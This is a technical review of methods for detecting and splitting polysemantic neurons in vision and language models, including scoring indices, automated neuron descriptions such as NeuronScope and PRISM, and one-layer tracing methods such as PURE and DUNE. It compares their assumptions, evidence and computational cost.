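A simpler score has better evidence behind it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, split a neuron's top images into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and compute

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sums

This compares the clusters directly, which D doesn't do. In the made-up examples, the dog-and-maze neuron gets 0.53 and the poodle-and-collie neuron gets 0.16, so the two are now ranked in the correct order.

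The researchers compared the score with the judgements of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant looked at the top 20 image patches for a series of neurons and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Some of the image sets had a known answer, because they came either from one clear neuron or from a mixture of two. The researchers excluded participants who got fewer than 72% of these right, which left 85 of 108 sets of results. The SemanticLens measures, including this one, had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. The polysemanticity score also did better than a measure of how much clustering improves the similarity of the images, which is close to how PURE looks for polysemantic neurons.

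The two approaches may give different answers about which networks are more polysemantic. PURE found signs that ResNet-34 was less polysemantic than the wider ResNet-101, while Dreyer, Berend and colleagues found higher polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet-18. Bağcı and colleagues used a version of the SemanticLens score as an extra check on DUNE, and DUNE's subunits had the second-lowest polysemanticity of the methods they compared.

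People's judgements are a reasonable test of whether a score finds neurons that look confusing, though people would probably misjudge a triangle detector just as CLIP does.

Another way to test a score is to use a system whose features are known. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) compare each SAE feature with known concepts and define its polysemanticity as 1 minus its highest squared cosine similarity to any of them. A feature that matches one concept exactly scores 0, and a feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5. They prove that, for the best SAEs, less polysemantic features never come with better reconstruction or fewer active features, and often come with worse reconstruction or more active features.

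This gives a way to test measures on real models, where nobody knows the true concepts. If a measure doesn't show the expected trade-off across many SAEs, it probably isn't tracking polysemanticity. Mencattini and colleagues applied the test to SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, and none of the widely used measures clearly passed. AutoInterp, one of the most compute-intensive, did worse than much simpler ones. The test compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't apply directly to an index that ranks the channels of one network.

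Gupta and Kumar have since proposed a different index in *DPMI*, where they write that the field still lacks a "principled continuous scalar" for polysemanticity. Their index fits a statistical model that infers the number of groups from the data, instead of trying two to five, and accounts for how different the groups are from one another. On a toy benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.877 and a rank correlation of 0.755 with the correct answers, better than seven other measures. These figures are lower than the original index's 0.987, but they come from a much more relevant test.

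The new index did less well on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic, where Fourier analysis provides an independent check. The rank correlation was 0.255, clearly better than chance but too low for choosing individual neurons with much confidence. Gupta and Kumar also used the index to decide how to divide an SAE's capacity among neurons. This raised the reconstruction R² by 0.010 for the most polysemantic quarter of the neurons.

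## Automatic descriptions of neurons that respond to several things

The Polysemanticity Index summarizes a neuron as one number. Another way to screen neurons is to have a language model read the texts that activate each neuron and describe the neuron in words. Neither method requires tracing the neuron's inputs. If the model gives several unrelated descriptions of a neuron, that neuron is a good candidate for closer study.

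### One description for each neuron in GPT-2

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the five excerpts that activated it most, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation. Cammarata, who had the idea, now argues that most neurons have one main job.

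The researchers scored the explanations by simulation. GPT-4 received an explanation and some new excerpts, and predicted how strongly the neuron responded to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number above 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Some later work also found low scores. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), single explanations averaged between 0.16 and 0.24, depending on the type of neuron.

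Huang and colleagues also audited 300 of the neurons that scored above 0.8. They wrote sentences containing things that fitted each explanation, and the neuron was active on 64% of them. Only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. One neuron supposedly responded to days of the week, but it did not activate on one "Thursday" and did activate on a sentence about Philadelphia. The researchers also swapped neurons' activations between prompts to see whether the model's answers changed accordingly, and found no evidence that the neurons did what their explanations described.

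Simulation missed these errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the mistake will rarely lower the score because few random excerpts contain "2001". EleutherAI, a research group, gives a similar example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but simulation tends to favour broad explanations.

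### How a second meaning disappears

A neuron can score well even if its explanation leaves out one of its meanings. Suppose its activation is 8 on "poodle", 4 on "maze" and 0 on three other words. Given the explanation "dogs", the simulator predicts 10 for "poodle" and 0 for the other four words. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.875, so this neuron would count as well explained.

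The top five excerpts could all be about dogs, so GPT-4 may never have received an example of the second meaning. If it did receive examples of both, it still had to write one short explanation, which encourages a description of something dogs and mazes have in common. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that such explanations are often as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics".

Human raters may not notice either. In many studies, they see the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of activating examples that the description covers. Raters would accept "animals" as a description of a neuron that responds only to poodles, because nobody checks whether other animals activate it.

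### NeuronScope

*NeuronScope* allows several descriptions per neuron. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes long draft explanations that include every plausible pattern.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into sentences with one condition each, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
3. An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and HDBSCAN clusters them. The sentence nearest the centre of each cluster becomes one of the neuron's descriptions.
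4. GPT-4o revises each description in up to five rounds. It writes eight new versions per round, and a simulator based on Llama 3.1 8B scores them against the neuron's real activations. GPT-4o sees the earlier versions with their scores, so it can build on the best ones.

Step 3 clusters sentences about the neuron rather than the texts that activate it, so no later step will recover a meaning that the drafts miss.

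The experiments covered four layers in each of three language models. These are averages over the layers:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision raised the score in every layer, by about 0.05 to 0.10. But the only scored baseline is NeuronScope without revision, so these figures don't show whether several descriptions are better than one. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the program keeps whichever of up to 40 versions scores best on held-out texts, and the paper doesn't mention using separate texts for the final score.

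Llama's lower scores also don't necessarily mean that its descriptions are worse. If the test texts cover all of a neuron's meanings, separate descriptions will score lower the more meanings it has. Suppose a neuron is active on 20% of tokens, always equally strongly, and its meanings are equally common. A flawless description of one meaning would have a correlation of 0.67 with the neuron's activations if the neuron had two meanings, and 0.41 if it had five.

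The number of descriptions is also a poor measure of how many meanings a neuron has. Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama has six descriptions, all about code, and three of them concern the # sign or the start of a comment. One draft described the neuron as responding to words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions includes this.

The researchers compared NeuronScope with an existing single-description method only through examples. For one neuron, the existing method produced a list of eight American towns, including Corvallis and Stillwater, with a note that a university often appears nearby. NeuronScope produced three descriptions: the town of Rolla, towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world. Each successive description includes the previous one, and the existing method's single description is arguably more useful.

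NeuronScope also analysed only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so its averages may not hold for the rest.

### PRISM

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, clusters the texts that most activate each neuron or SAE feature. It samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, converts each to a vector with a sentence encoder, and sorts the vectors into five clusters with k-means. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a short description of each cluster from its 20 highest-activating excerpts, with the most active tokens highlighted.

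PRISM always produces five descriptions. To measure how similar they are, it converts them to vectors and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. A low average suggests a polysemantic neuron. One GPT-2 XL neuron scored 0.38, and people who read the same clusters gave it 0.40. For an SAE feature that responds to expressions of time, all five descriptions mentioned time and the score was high. The study with people had only seven participants and eight neurons or features, but their ratings agreed well with the automatic scores overall. The scores showed no consistent trend with depth in the four models tested, unlike the Polysemanticity Index in ResNet-50.

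To test a description, Gemini wrote ten texts that fitted it, and the researchers compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The AUROC is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a random one:

| Units described | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five | Best single-description method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
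| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The researchers emphasise the "best of five" column, but there PRISM gets five attempts against one. With only ten fitting texts per description, the best of five meaningless descriptions would average about 0.61. The GPT-2 XL figure of 0.85 is well above that, so PRISM usually finds at least one good description for these neurons.

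The average score across a neuron's descriptions is a better test of whether the neuron has several meanings, because texts that fit a real meaning should activate the neuron. On GPT-2 XL, PRISM's average is about the same as the score of OpenAI's single explanations, which is a decent result for five descriptions. On Llama, PRISM's average is close to chance, so many of the supposed meanings are probably wrong. Using more clusters raised the best description's score but lowered the average.

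SAE features may score low partly because of the scoring formula. As printed, it counts ties as failures, and an SAE feature can be exactly zero throughout a text. If the feature is zero throughout both texts being compared, the result is a tie and counts as a failure for the description. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that neurons are easier to describe reliably than SAE features.

### What the descriptions cost

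According to an appendix to the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the method takes about nine minutes per neuron or feature on one A100 GPU, plus three minutes to write the test texts. At nine minutes each, the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take over five years on one GPU. Processing many neurons together should reduce this, since they can share the pass through the text collection. The benchmark covered only about 60 neurons or features per model.

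The NeuronScope paper doesn't report the time or price per neuron, but it acknowledges that revision adds computation. For a Llama neuron with five descriptions, the simulator may have to score up to 200 candidate versions.

Generating a single description of a feature has become very cheap. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), a post about EleutherAI's work, estimates that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is about 0.1 or 0.6 cents per feature, compared with about 13 cents for earlier methods.

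### Clarity and polysemanticity in image models

For image models, one can compare images directly, without a language model. SemanticLens, the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, uses CLIP or a similar model to convert the image patches that most activate a neuron into vectors. A neuron's average vector stabilized with about 30 patches.

Clarity measures how easily a person could see a common theme. Like the C-Score used for DUNE, it averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of patches, but weights every patch equally.

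Polysemanticity is the two-cluster score from the previous section, 1 minus the cosine similarity of the clusters' summed vectors. The two measures answer different questions, as three made-up neurons with 30 patches each illustrate:

| Patches | Similarity within each half | Similarity between halves | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 poodles, 15 collies | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
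| 15 dogs, 15 mazes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 30 patches with no visible theme | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Splitting the third neuron in two would probably achieve little, because its low polysemanticity shows that the patches don't form two groups. It may respond to something abstract, or to many things at once. Ranking neurons by clarity alone would still put it first for splitting. In a screen, the most promising neurons to split are those with both low clarity and high polysemanticity.

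SemanticLens can also name a neuron by comparing the average of its patch vectors with a list of text labels. This has the same weakness as a single written explanation, because the average of dog and maze vectors may match neither label well. One could average and name each cluster separately with little extra computation.

The researchers also used the measures to compare ways of training networks. Penalizing total neuron activity made neurons clearer and less polysemantic. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the neurons of one network clearer but also more redundant.

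### Weak and rare responses

All these methods start from strong activations, which account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top 10% accounted for only 31%.

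A neuron's weaker responses can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in a late layer responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. A description based on its top 15 images would probably mention only the snow. The two meanings might be related, since photographs of huskies often include snow, but the descriptions aren't enough to determine whether they are.

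Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as 3 × "snow" + 1 × "dog". They choose the concepts and weights to predict the neuron's activation on all the images, including those that barely activate it. This can capture a weaker second meaning if the list of candidate concepts includes it.

Sampling weaker activations doesn't necessarily solve the problem for language models. When PRISM used the weakest quarter of GPT-2 XL's activations instead of the top 1%, the best-of-five AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.69. Rare meanings are even harder to describe, because a method can't describe a pattern that its text collection doesn't contain.

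### Two descriptions of one mechanism

Two accurate descriptions of a neuron may refer to one mechanism in two contexts. NeuronScope's main example of a neuron with several meanings responds to misspelled words, to strings of letters that don't resemble any word, and to unusual runs of vowels or consonants. A single detector of odd spellings could produce all three responses. Similarly, the SemanticLens paper reports that ResNet-50 uses one mop-like texture to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. CLIP would probably represent the mop and the dog as different subjects despite the shared texture.

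Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the example of a transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on several clusters of texts, with no obvious general pattern in the active words. They traced which earlier tokens had contributed to the activation through attention heads, and found earlier mentions of the same thing or words such as "the", "this" and "former". The feature therefore seems to respond to things that the text has already introduced. A language model that saw only the active words would have had little chance of finding this pattern.

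The opposite mistake, giving two separate mechanisms a single description, is also possible. The SemanticLens paper notes that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are similar in meaning, but a network that distinguishes the two animals may detect them quite differently. If both activated one neuron, "stripes" would be a reasonable description of both mechanisms.

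## The shared assumption that each meaning has its own inputs

If "stripes" describes two mechanisms that excite one neuron, tracing the neuron's inputs should reveal both, provided the mechanisms have different inputs. Most tracing methods look for these differences only one layer back.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, traced neurons back to the pixels. They scored every connection between two channels in the earlier layers by the activity it passes on, multiplied by the gradient of the target neuron, ignoring signs. They added up the scores over a set of images, kept the highest-scoring connections and set the rest to zero, without retraining. A random sample of images gave a small circuit for the neuron as a whole, while a cluster of similar images gave a smaller subcircuit for that kind of image. For one neuron, they found separate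 subcircuits for terriers and metal.

| Method | Networks | Labels needed | Layers traced | How it groups examples | Type of split | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracing (Olah and colleagues) | InceptionV1 | None | Several | By eye | None | Weights between neurons with known meanings |
| Circuit pruning (Hamblin and colleagues) | AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet-18 | None | All earlier layers | Clusters of images | Pruned copies of the network | Match with the neuron's original activations |
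| PURE (Dreyer and colleagues) | Three ResNets | None | One | k-means | Virtual | CLIP distances |
| Neuron embeddings (Foote) | GPT-2 small | None | Only the vector entering the MLP | Hierarchical clustering | Virtual | Distances between clusters, examples |
| Channel splitting (Hesse and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Image classes | One | By class | Real, with a residual channel | Activations on held-out photographs, generated images |
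| DUNE (Bağcı and colleagues) | Image transformers, ConvNeXtV2, two small language models | None | One | HDBSCAN | Real | Interpretability scores, random-split control, caption edits |

Most of these methods depend on some version of the same argument:

1. Different meanings reach the neuron through different inputs.
2. The layer just before the neuron shows the difference.
3. The neuron's strongest activations include all its meanings.
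4. Separate clusters of inputs are separate meanings.

Bağcı and colleagues state openly that the first claim is an assumption, and they describe looking back only one layer as common practice. Researchers discuss the other two claims less often, although both affect how many meanings a method finds.

### Meanings that share inputs

Photographs of a dog and a maze have different pixels, so their inputs always differ somewhere. The claim is useful only if the contributions at some layer differ enough to sort the photographs.

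There is decent evidence that a neuron's different meanings often have their own inputs. DUNE's subunits scored much better than random divisions of the same weights. Hamblin and colleagues found that some neurons depend on very few connections. One AlexNet neuron had 12,864 connections in the layers before it, but a circuit of just 13 produced activations that correlated highly with the neuron's original ones on 2,000 images. A neuron that needs so few connections could easily have separate routes for separate meanings. Other neurons changed a lot when the researchers removed most of their connections, and it is less clear that their meanings have separate routes.

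Two meanings can also have distinct contribution vectors and still share every weight with some other meaning. Suppose a neuron has three upstream neurons, which respond to curves, straight edges and red, each with a weight of 1. Tomatoes excite it through curves and red, bicycles through curves and straight edges, and stop signs through straight edges and red. Any two of these contribution vectors have a similarity of 0.5, so clustering should find three tidy groups. But each weight serves two meanings, and DUNE's rule divides it between them:

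| | Curves | Straight edges | Red | Response to a tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tomato subunit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bicycle subunit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stop-sign subunit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Half the response to a tomato comes from the wrong subunits. PURE would still label all three kinds of image correctly, because it only requires the vectors to differ. Actually splitting the neuron also requires weights that belong mainly to one meaning.

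Real neurons have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the overlap may usually be smaller. In the channels that Hesse and colleagues split, the wrong copy responded only weakly on average. But they had chosen channels whose inputs for the two classes were fairly different.

### When an upstream neuron has both meanings

The layer just before the dog-and-maze neuron may not distinguish dogs from mazes. Suppose the neuron has only two upstream neurons. One responds to both fur and parallel walls, and connects to it with a weight of 2. The other responds to contrast and connects with a weight of 1.

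One layer further back, separate neurons detect fur and walls, and both feed the mixed neuron with a weight of 1. An edge detector feeds the contrast neuron, also with a weight of 1. The fur detector has an activation of 1.5 on the dog photograph and 0 on the maze, and the wall detector has the reverse. The edge detector has an activation of 0.1 on both. With all biases at 0, the contributions are:

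| Layer | Neuron responds to | Dog | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One back | Fur and parallel walls | 3 | 3 |
| One back | Contrast | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two back | Fur | 3 | 0 |
| Two back | Parallel walls | 0 | 3 |
| Two back | Edges | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One layer back, the contribution vectors for the dog and maze photographs are identical, so no clustering algorithm can separate them. Dividing the neuron's weights into subunits doesn't help either, because the two upstream activations are 1.5 and 0.1 on both photographs, and any subunit built from them responds equally to both. Two layers back, the vectors' similarity is only about 0.001.

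DUNE and the method of Hesse and colleagues add a split neuron's parts back together before the next nonlinear function. The next layer therefore still receives a mixed input, even if the mixed upstream neuron is split first, working from the earliest layer to the last. Keeping the parts separate would require a rule for dividing each ReLU's output among them.

The best reply is that identical vectors should be rare, because nearly all the important upstream neurons would have to mix the same two meanings. Suppose dogs activate a neuron through ten upstream neurons that contribute 1 each, and mazes do the same. If the two groups share one upstream neuron, the similarity is only 0.1. If they share five, it is 0.5, and Hesse and colleagues would no longer count the neuron as polysemantic. A few mixed upstream neurons therefore have little effect, but many could cause the method to miss a second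 meaning.

PURE's apparent triangle detector, neuron #271, could be a real case of this. Upstream neurons that respond to both windmills and dogs' ears would contribute similarly to #271's response to each kind of image, even if #271 didn't detect a shape they share. Tracing further upstream could help decide between the two explanations. If the same line and corner detectors drive the response to both, #271 probably does detect triangles.

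However, tracing further back picks up more differences that have nothing to do with meaning. For example, left-facing and right-facing dog heads reach InceptionV1's dog-head neuron by separate pathways. At the pixels, nearly every photograph has its own pattern of inputs. The useful depth probably varies between neurons, and one could look for it by clustering the same images by their contributions at several depths.

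### Meanings among the weaker responses

Most tracing methods look for clusters only among a neuron's strong activations, which account for a small part of its total effect on the network. A meaning that never excites the neuron strongly won't get its own cluster, and a method may then assign images with that meaning to a different meaning's cluster.

If we show a chessboard to the original dog-and-maze neuron, which has four upstream neurons, only the one for sharp contrast responds, and it contributes 0.5. This is too weak for the chessboard to be among the top examples. Neither PURE nor a method that compared directions would classify it well. PURE uses straight-line distance and would count the chessboard as a dog, because its vector is 2.3 from the dog centre and 2.6 from the maze centre. The other method would count it as a maze, with a similarity of 0.23 to the maze photograph and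 0.04 to the dog.

Researchers can at least use a trace to detect that the strong examples lack some causes. A faint dog produces a contribution vector in the same direction as a clear one, so a weak response with a familiar cause should lie close to an existing cluster once the vectors are scaled to length 1. Researchers could sample a neuron's weak responses and count how many lie far from every cluster. If few did, the strong examples would have covered most of what the neuron does.

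DUNE provides some indirect evidence on this. It found more subunits when Bağcı and colleagues raised the number of positions per neuron from 60,000 to 400,000, which brought in weaker activations. The extra subunits might represent meanings that occur only among the weaker activations. But they might also result from the larger sample, because the minimum cluster size stayed at 1,000. A meaning found in 1% of the positions would have 600 examples in the smaller set, too few for a cluster, and 4,000 in the larger one, so it could gain a subunit even if it excited the neuron strongly.

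The larger set did produce subunits that were easier to predict over the whole range of activations. SIM@1, the correlation between a unit's activity and its best single concept, rose from 28.6 to 34.1. It rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 for random divisions into similar numbers of subunits, so having more subunits probably explains little of the improvement.

Hesse and colleagues partly avoid the problem by averaging over all the training images in a class, including those that excite the channel weakly. But this only works for meanings that match a labelled class.

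### A dog from the front and from the side

A neuron can also have two clusters of inputs and only one meaning. Suppose a dog detector has upstream neurons for faces seen from the front, bodies seen from the side, and fur. A dog facing the camera might contribute (3, 0, 1) and a dog in profile (0, 3, 1). Both give the detector an activation of 4, but the vectors' similarity is only 0.1. The clock and cauliflower vectors of channel #1660 had a similarity of 0.47, so by this measure the dog detector looks more polysemantic than the channel with two unrelated meanings.

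PURE and DUNE compare individual images, so they would probably split the dog detector. The method of Hesse and colleagues compares class averages, so it would probably leave the detector whole. If half the poodle photographs and half the collie photographs show the dog from the front, both classes have an average vector of (1.5, 1.5, 1), so their similarity is 1. Averaging therefore protects against this mistaken split, but it would also hide two real meanings within one class.

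The split is arguably still correct as a description of the mechanism, since the neuron does detect dogs in two ways, and someone trying to repair a fault in one of them would want to know that. But a neuron can have more clusters than meanings. In one DUNE run on DINOv2, for example, 673 of the layer's 768 neurons (88%) had more than one cluster, which does not establish that all 673 are polysemantic.

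There may be no single correct number of clusters. Foote compares the related behaviours of many GPT-2 neurons to feature splitting in SAEs, in which a broad feature divides into narrower ones as the SAE gets larger. A hierarchy of clusters shows which groups are close together, so a reader can decide whether to name "dogs from the front" and "dogs from the side" separately.

Comparing what the neuron does in each cluster might also help. If its activation makes the network favour dog breeds in both clusters, that is a reason to merge them. This wouldn't work in the penultimate layer of a ResNet, where Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE. A given activation there has the same effect on the class scores, whatever caused it.

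### Features spread over many neurons

Even if all four claims hold for every neuron, these methods can miss a feature that is spread thinly over a layer. If a feature adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons whose strongest activations are around 3, it will hardly affect which images or texts are among any neuron's top examples.

A feature that adds 0.1 to the activation of each of 100 neurons is much easier to detect along a direction that combines them than in any single neuron. If each neuron has a weight of 0.1, the direction has length 1, and the feature adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the weighted sum. If unrelated activity makes each neuron vary independently by about 0.5, the sum also varies by about 0.5. The feature is then twice as large as the usual variation in the sum, but only a fifth as large as the usual variation in one neuron, so splitting neurons one at a time can't recover it.

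This is the main argument for treating directions as the unit of analysis, as SAEs and transcoders do. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, transcoders were better than neurons at reconstructing a layer's output and recovering fine-grained concepts. An earlier attempt to make neurons less polysemantic had limited success. According to Foote, Elhage and colleagues gave a language model an activation function that encourages neurons to be active less often in work from 2022, but much of the polysemanticity moved to other neurons and to the step that rescales the activity.

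Defenders of neurons reply that the network itself computes with neurons. It applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, whereas an SAE's directions come from a second network trained afterwards. Hesse and colleagues accept that combinations of channels encode some concepts, but argue that each channel still encodes some information, which could also count as a concept. That is reasonable, but it makes "concept" so broad that the claim is hard to test.

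The recent experiments are stronger evidence. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a pruned set of neurons imitated the original model more faithfully than transcoders did. The transcoder features that didn't correspond to single neurons also didn't match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Some of those features may therefore reflect the transcoder's training more than the model. But the researchers also think the model uses some structure that single neurons don't capture, and they call for better ways to find it.

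Arora and colleagues showed that a few hundred neurons or fewer can control subject–verb agreement. This makes neurons a practical unit for tracing circuits, but a single feature, such as "the subject is plural", could still be spread over a hundred neurons.

The case for neurons is also weaker for the units that DUNE splits in transformers. These units are entries of the MLP's output, and the model adds them to the residual stream without first applying a nonlinear function to each one. The argument that the network computes with neurons applies to the neurons inside the MLP, not to these entries.

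The evidence is good enough to start with neurons in late MLP layers, and tracing is then simpler because there is no second network whose errors could mislead. Splitting neurons separately is unsuitable for listing everything a layer represents, because at best it divides a feature spread across neurons into many fragments, which someone then has to recognise and put back together.

### Testing the methods on known features

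In experiments on real networks, the correct split isn't known, so researchers have to rely on CLIP, language models or people to judge the splits. Small artificial tasks avoid this problem. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with 32 on-or-off inputs in eight groups of four. The correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one group are on, so the network has eight known features to detect.

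A network with eight hidden neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. The researchers then split each neuron into two, divided its incoming weights between the halves and continued training, without increasing the total number of non-zero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each group's inputs together, but only to 88.7% when it divided the inputs at random.

Dividing neurons according to which inputs belong together helps in this task. But Kong and colleagues gave their program the correct groups, so the experiment doesn't show that tracing would have found them. The random split also achieved nearly half the improvement, so better performance after a split isn't good evidence that the split is correct.

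The same network would make a good first test for PURE or DUNE. One could cluster each neuron's contribution vectors and check whether the clusters match the groups. Some inputs from other groups will be on at the same time and add noise, so the test isn't completely trivial. But it is easier than a test on a real network, because each feature has its own four inputs by design.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a much larger test with known answers, SynthSAEBench-16k. It has 16,384 known feature directions, some of them correlated or arranged in a hierarchy, and scores an SAE by how closely the SAE's features match those directions. However, the benchmark generates activations directly instead of computing them from an earlier layer, so there are no upstream inputs to trace.

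A decisive test would create polysemantic neurons with known meanings in a real network. Experimenters could take two neurons in the same layer that each clearly have one meaning, and replace them with a single neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of theirs. For example, merging neurons with weights of (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) would produce one with (2, 2, 1, 0.5), the same as the dog-and-maze neuron. The experimenters would know which images belong to which meaning and exactly how to divide the weights.

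Variations on this would test the other assumptions:

- Merging two neurons in an earlier layer would show how often tracing one layer back misses a second meaning.
- Shrinking one neuron's weights to a fifth before merging would show whether the methods find a meaning that causes only weak responses.
- Leaving some neurons unmerged, including ones that detect a single thing from several angles, would show how often the methods split a neuron that has one meaning.
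- Spreading one neuron's weights thinly over a hundred others would show what splitting neurons one at a time can't recover.

The people running the methods shouldn't know which neurons the experimenters have altered. They should also try random splits, clusters of raw activations and clusters of CLIP vectors on the same neurons. After each split, they could silence the upstream neurons assigned to one meaning and check whether the response to the other meaning remains.

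Merged neurons might be easier to split than natural ones, because training may combine features that already share inputs. The test should therefore also include networks like Kong and colleagues', in which the mixing arises during training. If tracing recovered the known features in both kinds of network and clustering activations didn't, the case for tracing would be strong. If tracing did no better than CLIP even on merged neurons with clearly different inputs, the extra computation would be hard to justify.

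## When a cheap first pass saves work

Scoring every neuron first and tracing only the high scorers saves work if scoring takes much less computation than tracing. It saves little when most neurons need tracing anyway, however little computation the scoring takes. Gupta and Kumar offer their index as a low-computation way to choose neurons for "intensive, neuron-specific analyses" such as PURE, but the published figures don't support such a large difference between scoring and tracing.

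### What the methods cost

| Method | Main work per neuron | Reported time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity Index | 50 image patches through CLIP | None |
| PURE | 100 backward passes through one layer | None |
| Neuron embeddings | Up to 100 vectors multiplied by the neuron's weights, then clustered | A few hours for about 37,000 neurons |
| DUNE | 400,000 contribution vectors, clustered | 26–30 hours for 768 neurons |

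DUNE's time works out at just over two minutes per neuron. If "a few hours" means three, Foote needed about 0.3 seconds per neuron, even though both methods compute the same kind of vector. (Foote's figure covers running the texts and collecting the examples, but clustering at most 100 vectors per neuron should add little.)

Clustering probably accounts for most of DUNE's time. At the speed Bağcı and colleagues measured on a faster GPU, running all of ImageNet's training images through DINOv2 would take about half an hour. Computing the contributions for the whole layer takes about a trillion multiplications, which an A100 can do in seconds. DUNE also has to cluster 400,000 vectors 768 times. A set of that size contains 80 billion pairs, compared with 4,950 for PURE's 100 images.

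The researchers also describe their code as unoptimised. It handles one neuron at a time, but the neurons can be processed independently, so eight GPUs could finish in under four hours. When the researchers compared clustering settings, they kept the computation manageable by using only 60,000 positions per neuron, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 44.

One-layer tracing on 100 examples takes very little computation, and it may take no more than the screen meant to avoid it. CLIP's image encoder does roughly four billion multiplications per patch, while a contribution vector takes one per upstream neuron, or 3,072 in the DINOv2 layer. If the activity of the layer below wasn't stored, the image also has to go through the network again. For ResNet-50 that is about another four billion multiplications, so in the worst case the two methods take about the same amount of computation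 per image.

Screening with CLIP even resembles the DINOv2 sorting that Dreyer and colleagues said takes a lot of computation, except for the extra step of finding the relevant part of each image.

Deeper tracing takes a lot of compute. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), EAP-ig, a leading method for finding circuits, needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the whole model for each text. EAP-ig explains a model's output rather than one neuron's activation, so this is only a rough guide. At that rate, tracing every neuron in GPT-2 small on 100 texts each would take about 7.4 million forward passes and 3.7 million backward passes, whereas Foote ran 10,000 texts through the model once.

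Intervention tests also need a new forward pass for every change, and someone has to design them. Gupta and Kumar swapped patches in only 10 of the 2,048 channels in layer4.

Human reading probably takes the most time. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need 341 hours for a layer of 2,048 neurons and about 6,100 hours, or three working years, for all of GPT-2 small.

### The break-even rule

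Suppose screening costs s per neuron and deep analysis costs d. The screen flags a fraction f of the neurons, and only those go on to deep analysis. For N neurons, the two plans cost

deep analysis of everything: N × d
screening first: N × s + f × N × d

Screening first is cheaper when s + f × d is less than d, or

s/d < 1 − f

The first pass saves a fraction 1 − f − s/d of the work of analysing everything. Both s and d should exclude work that both plans need, such as searching the dataset for each neuron's top examples.

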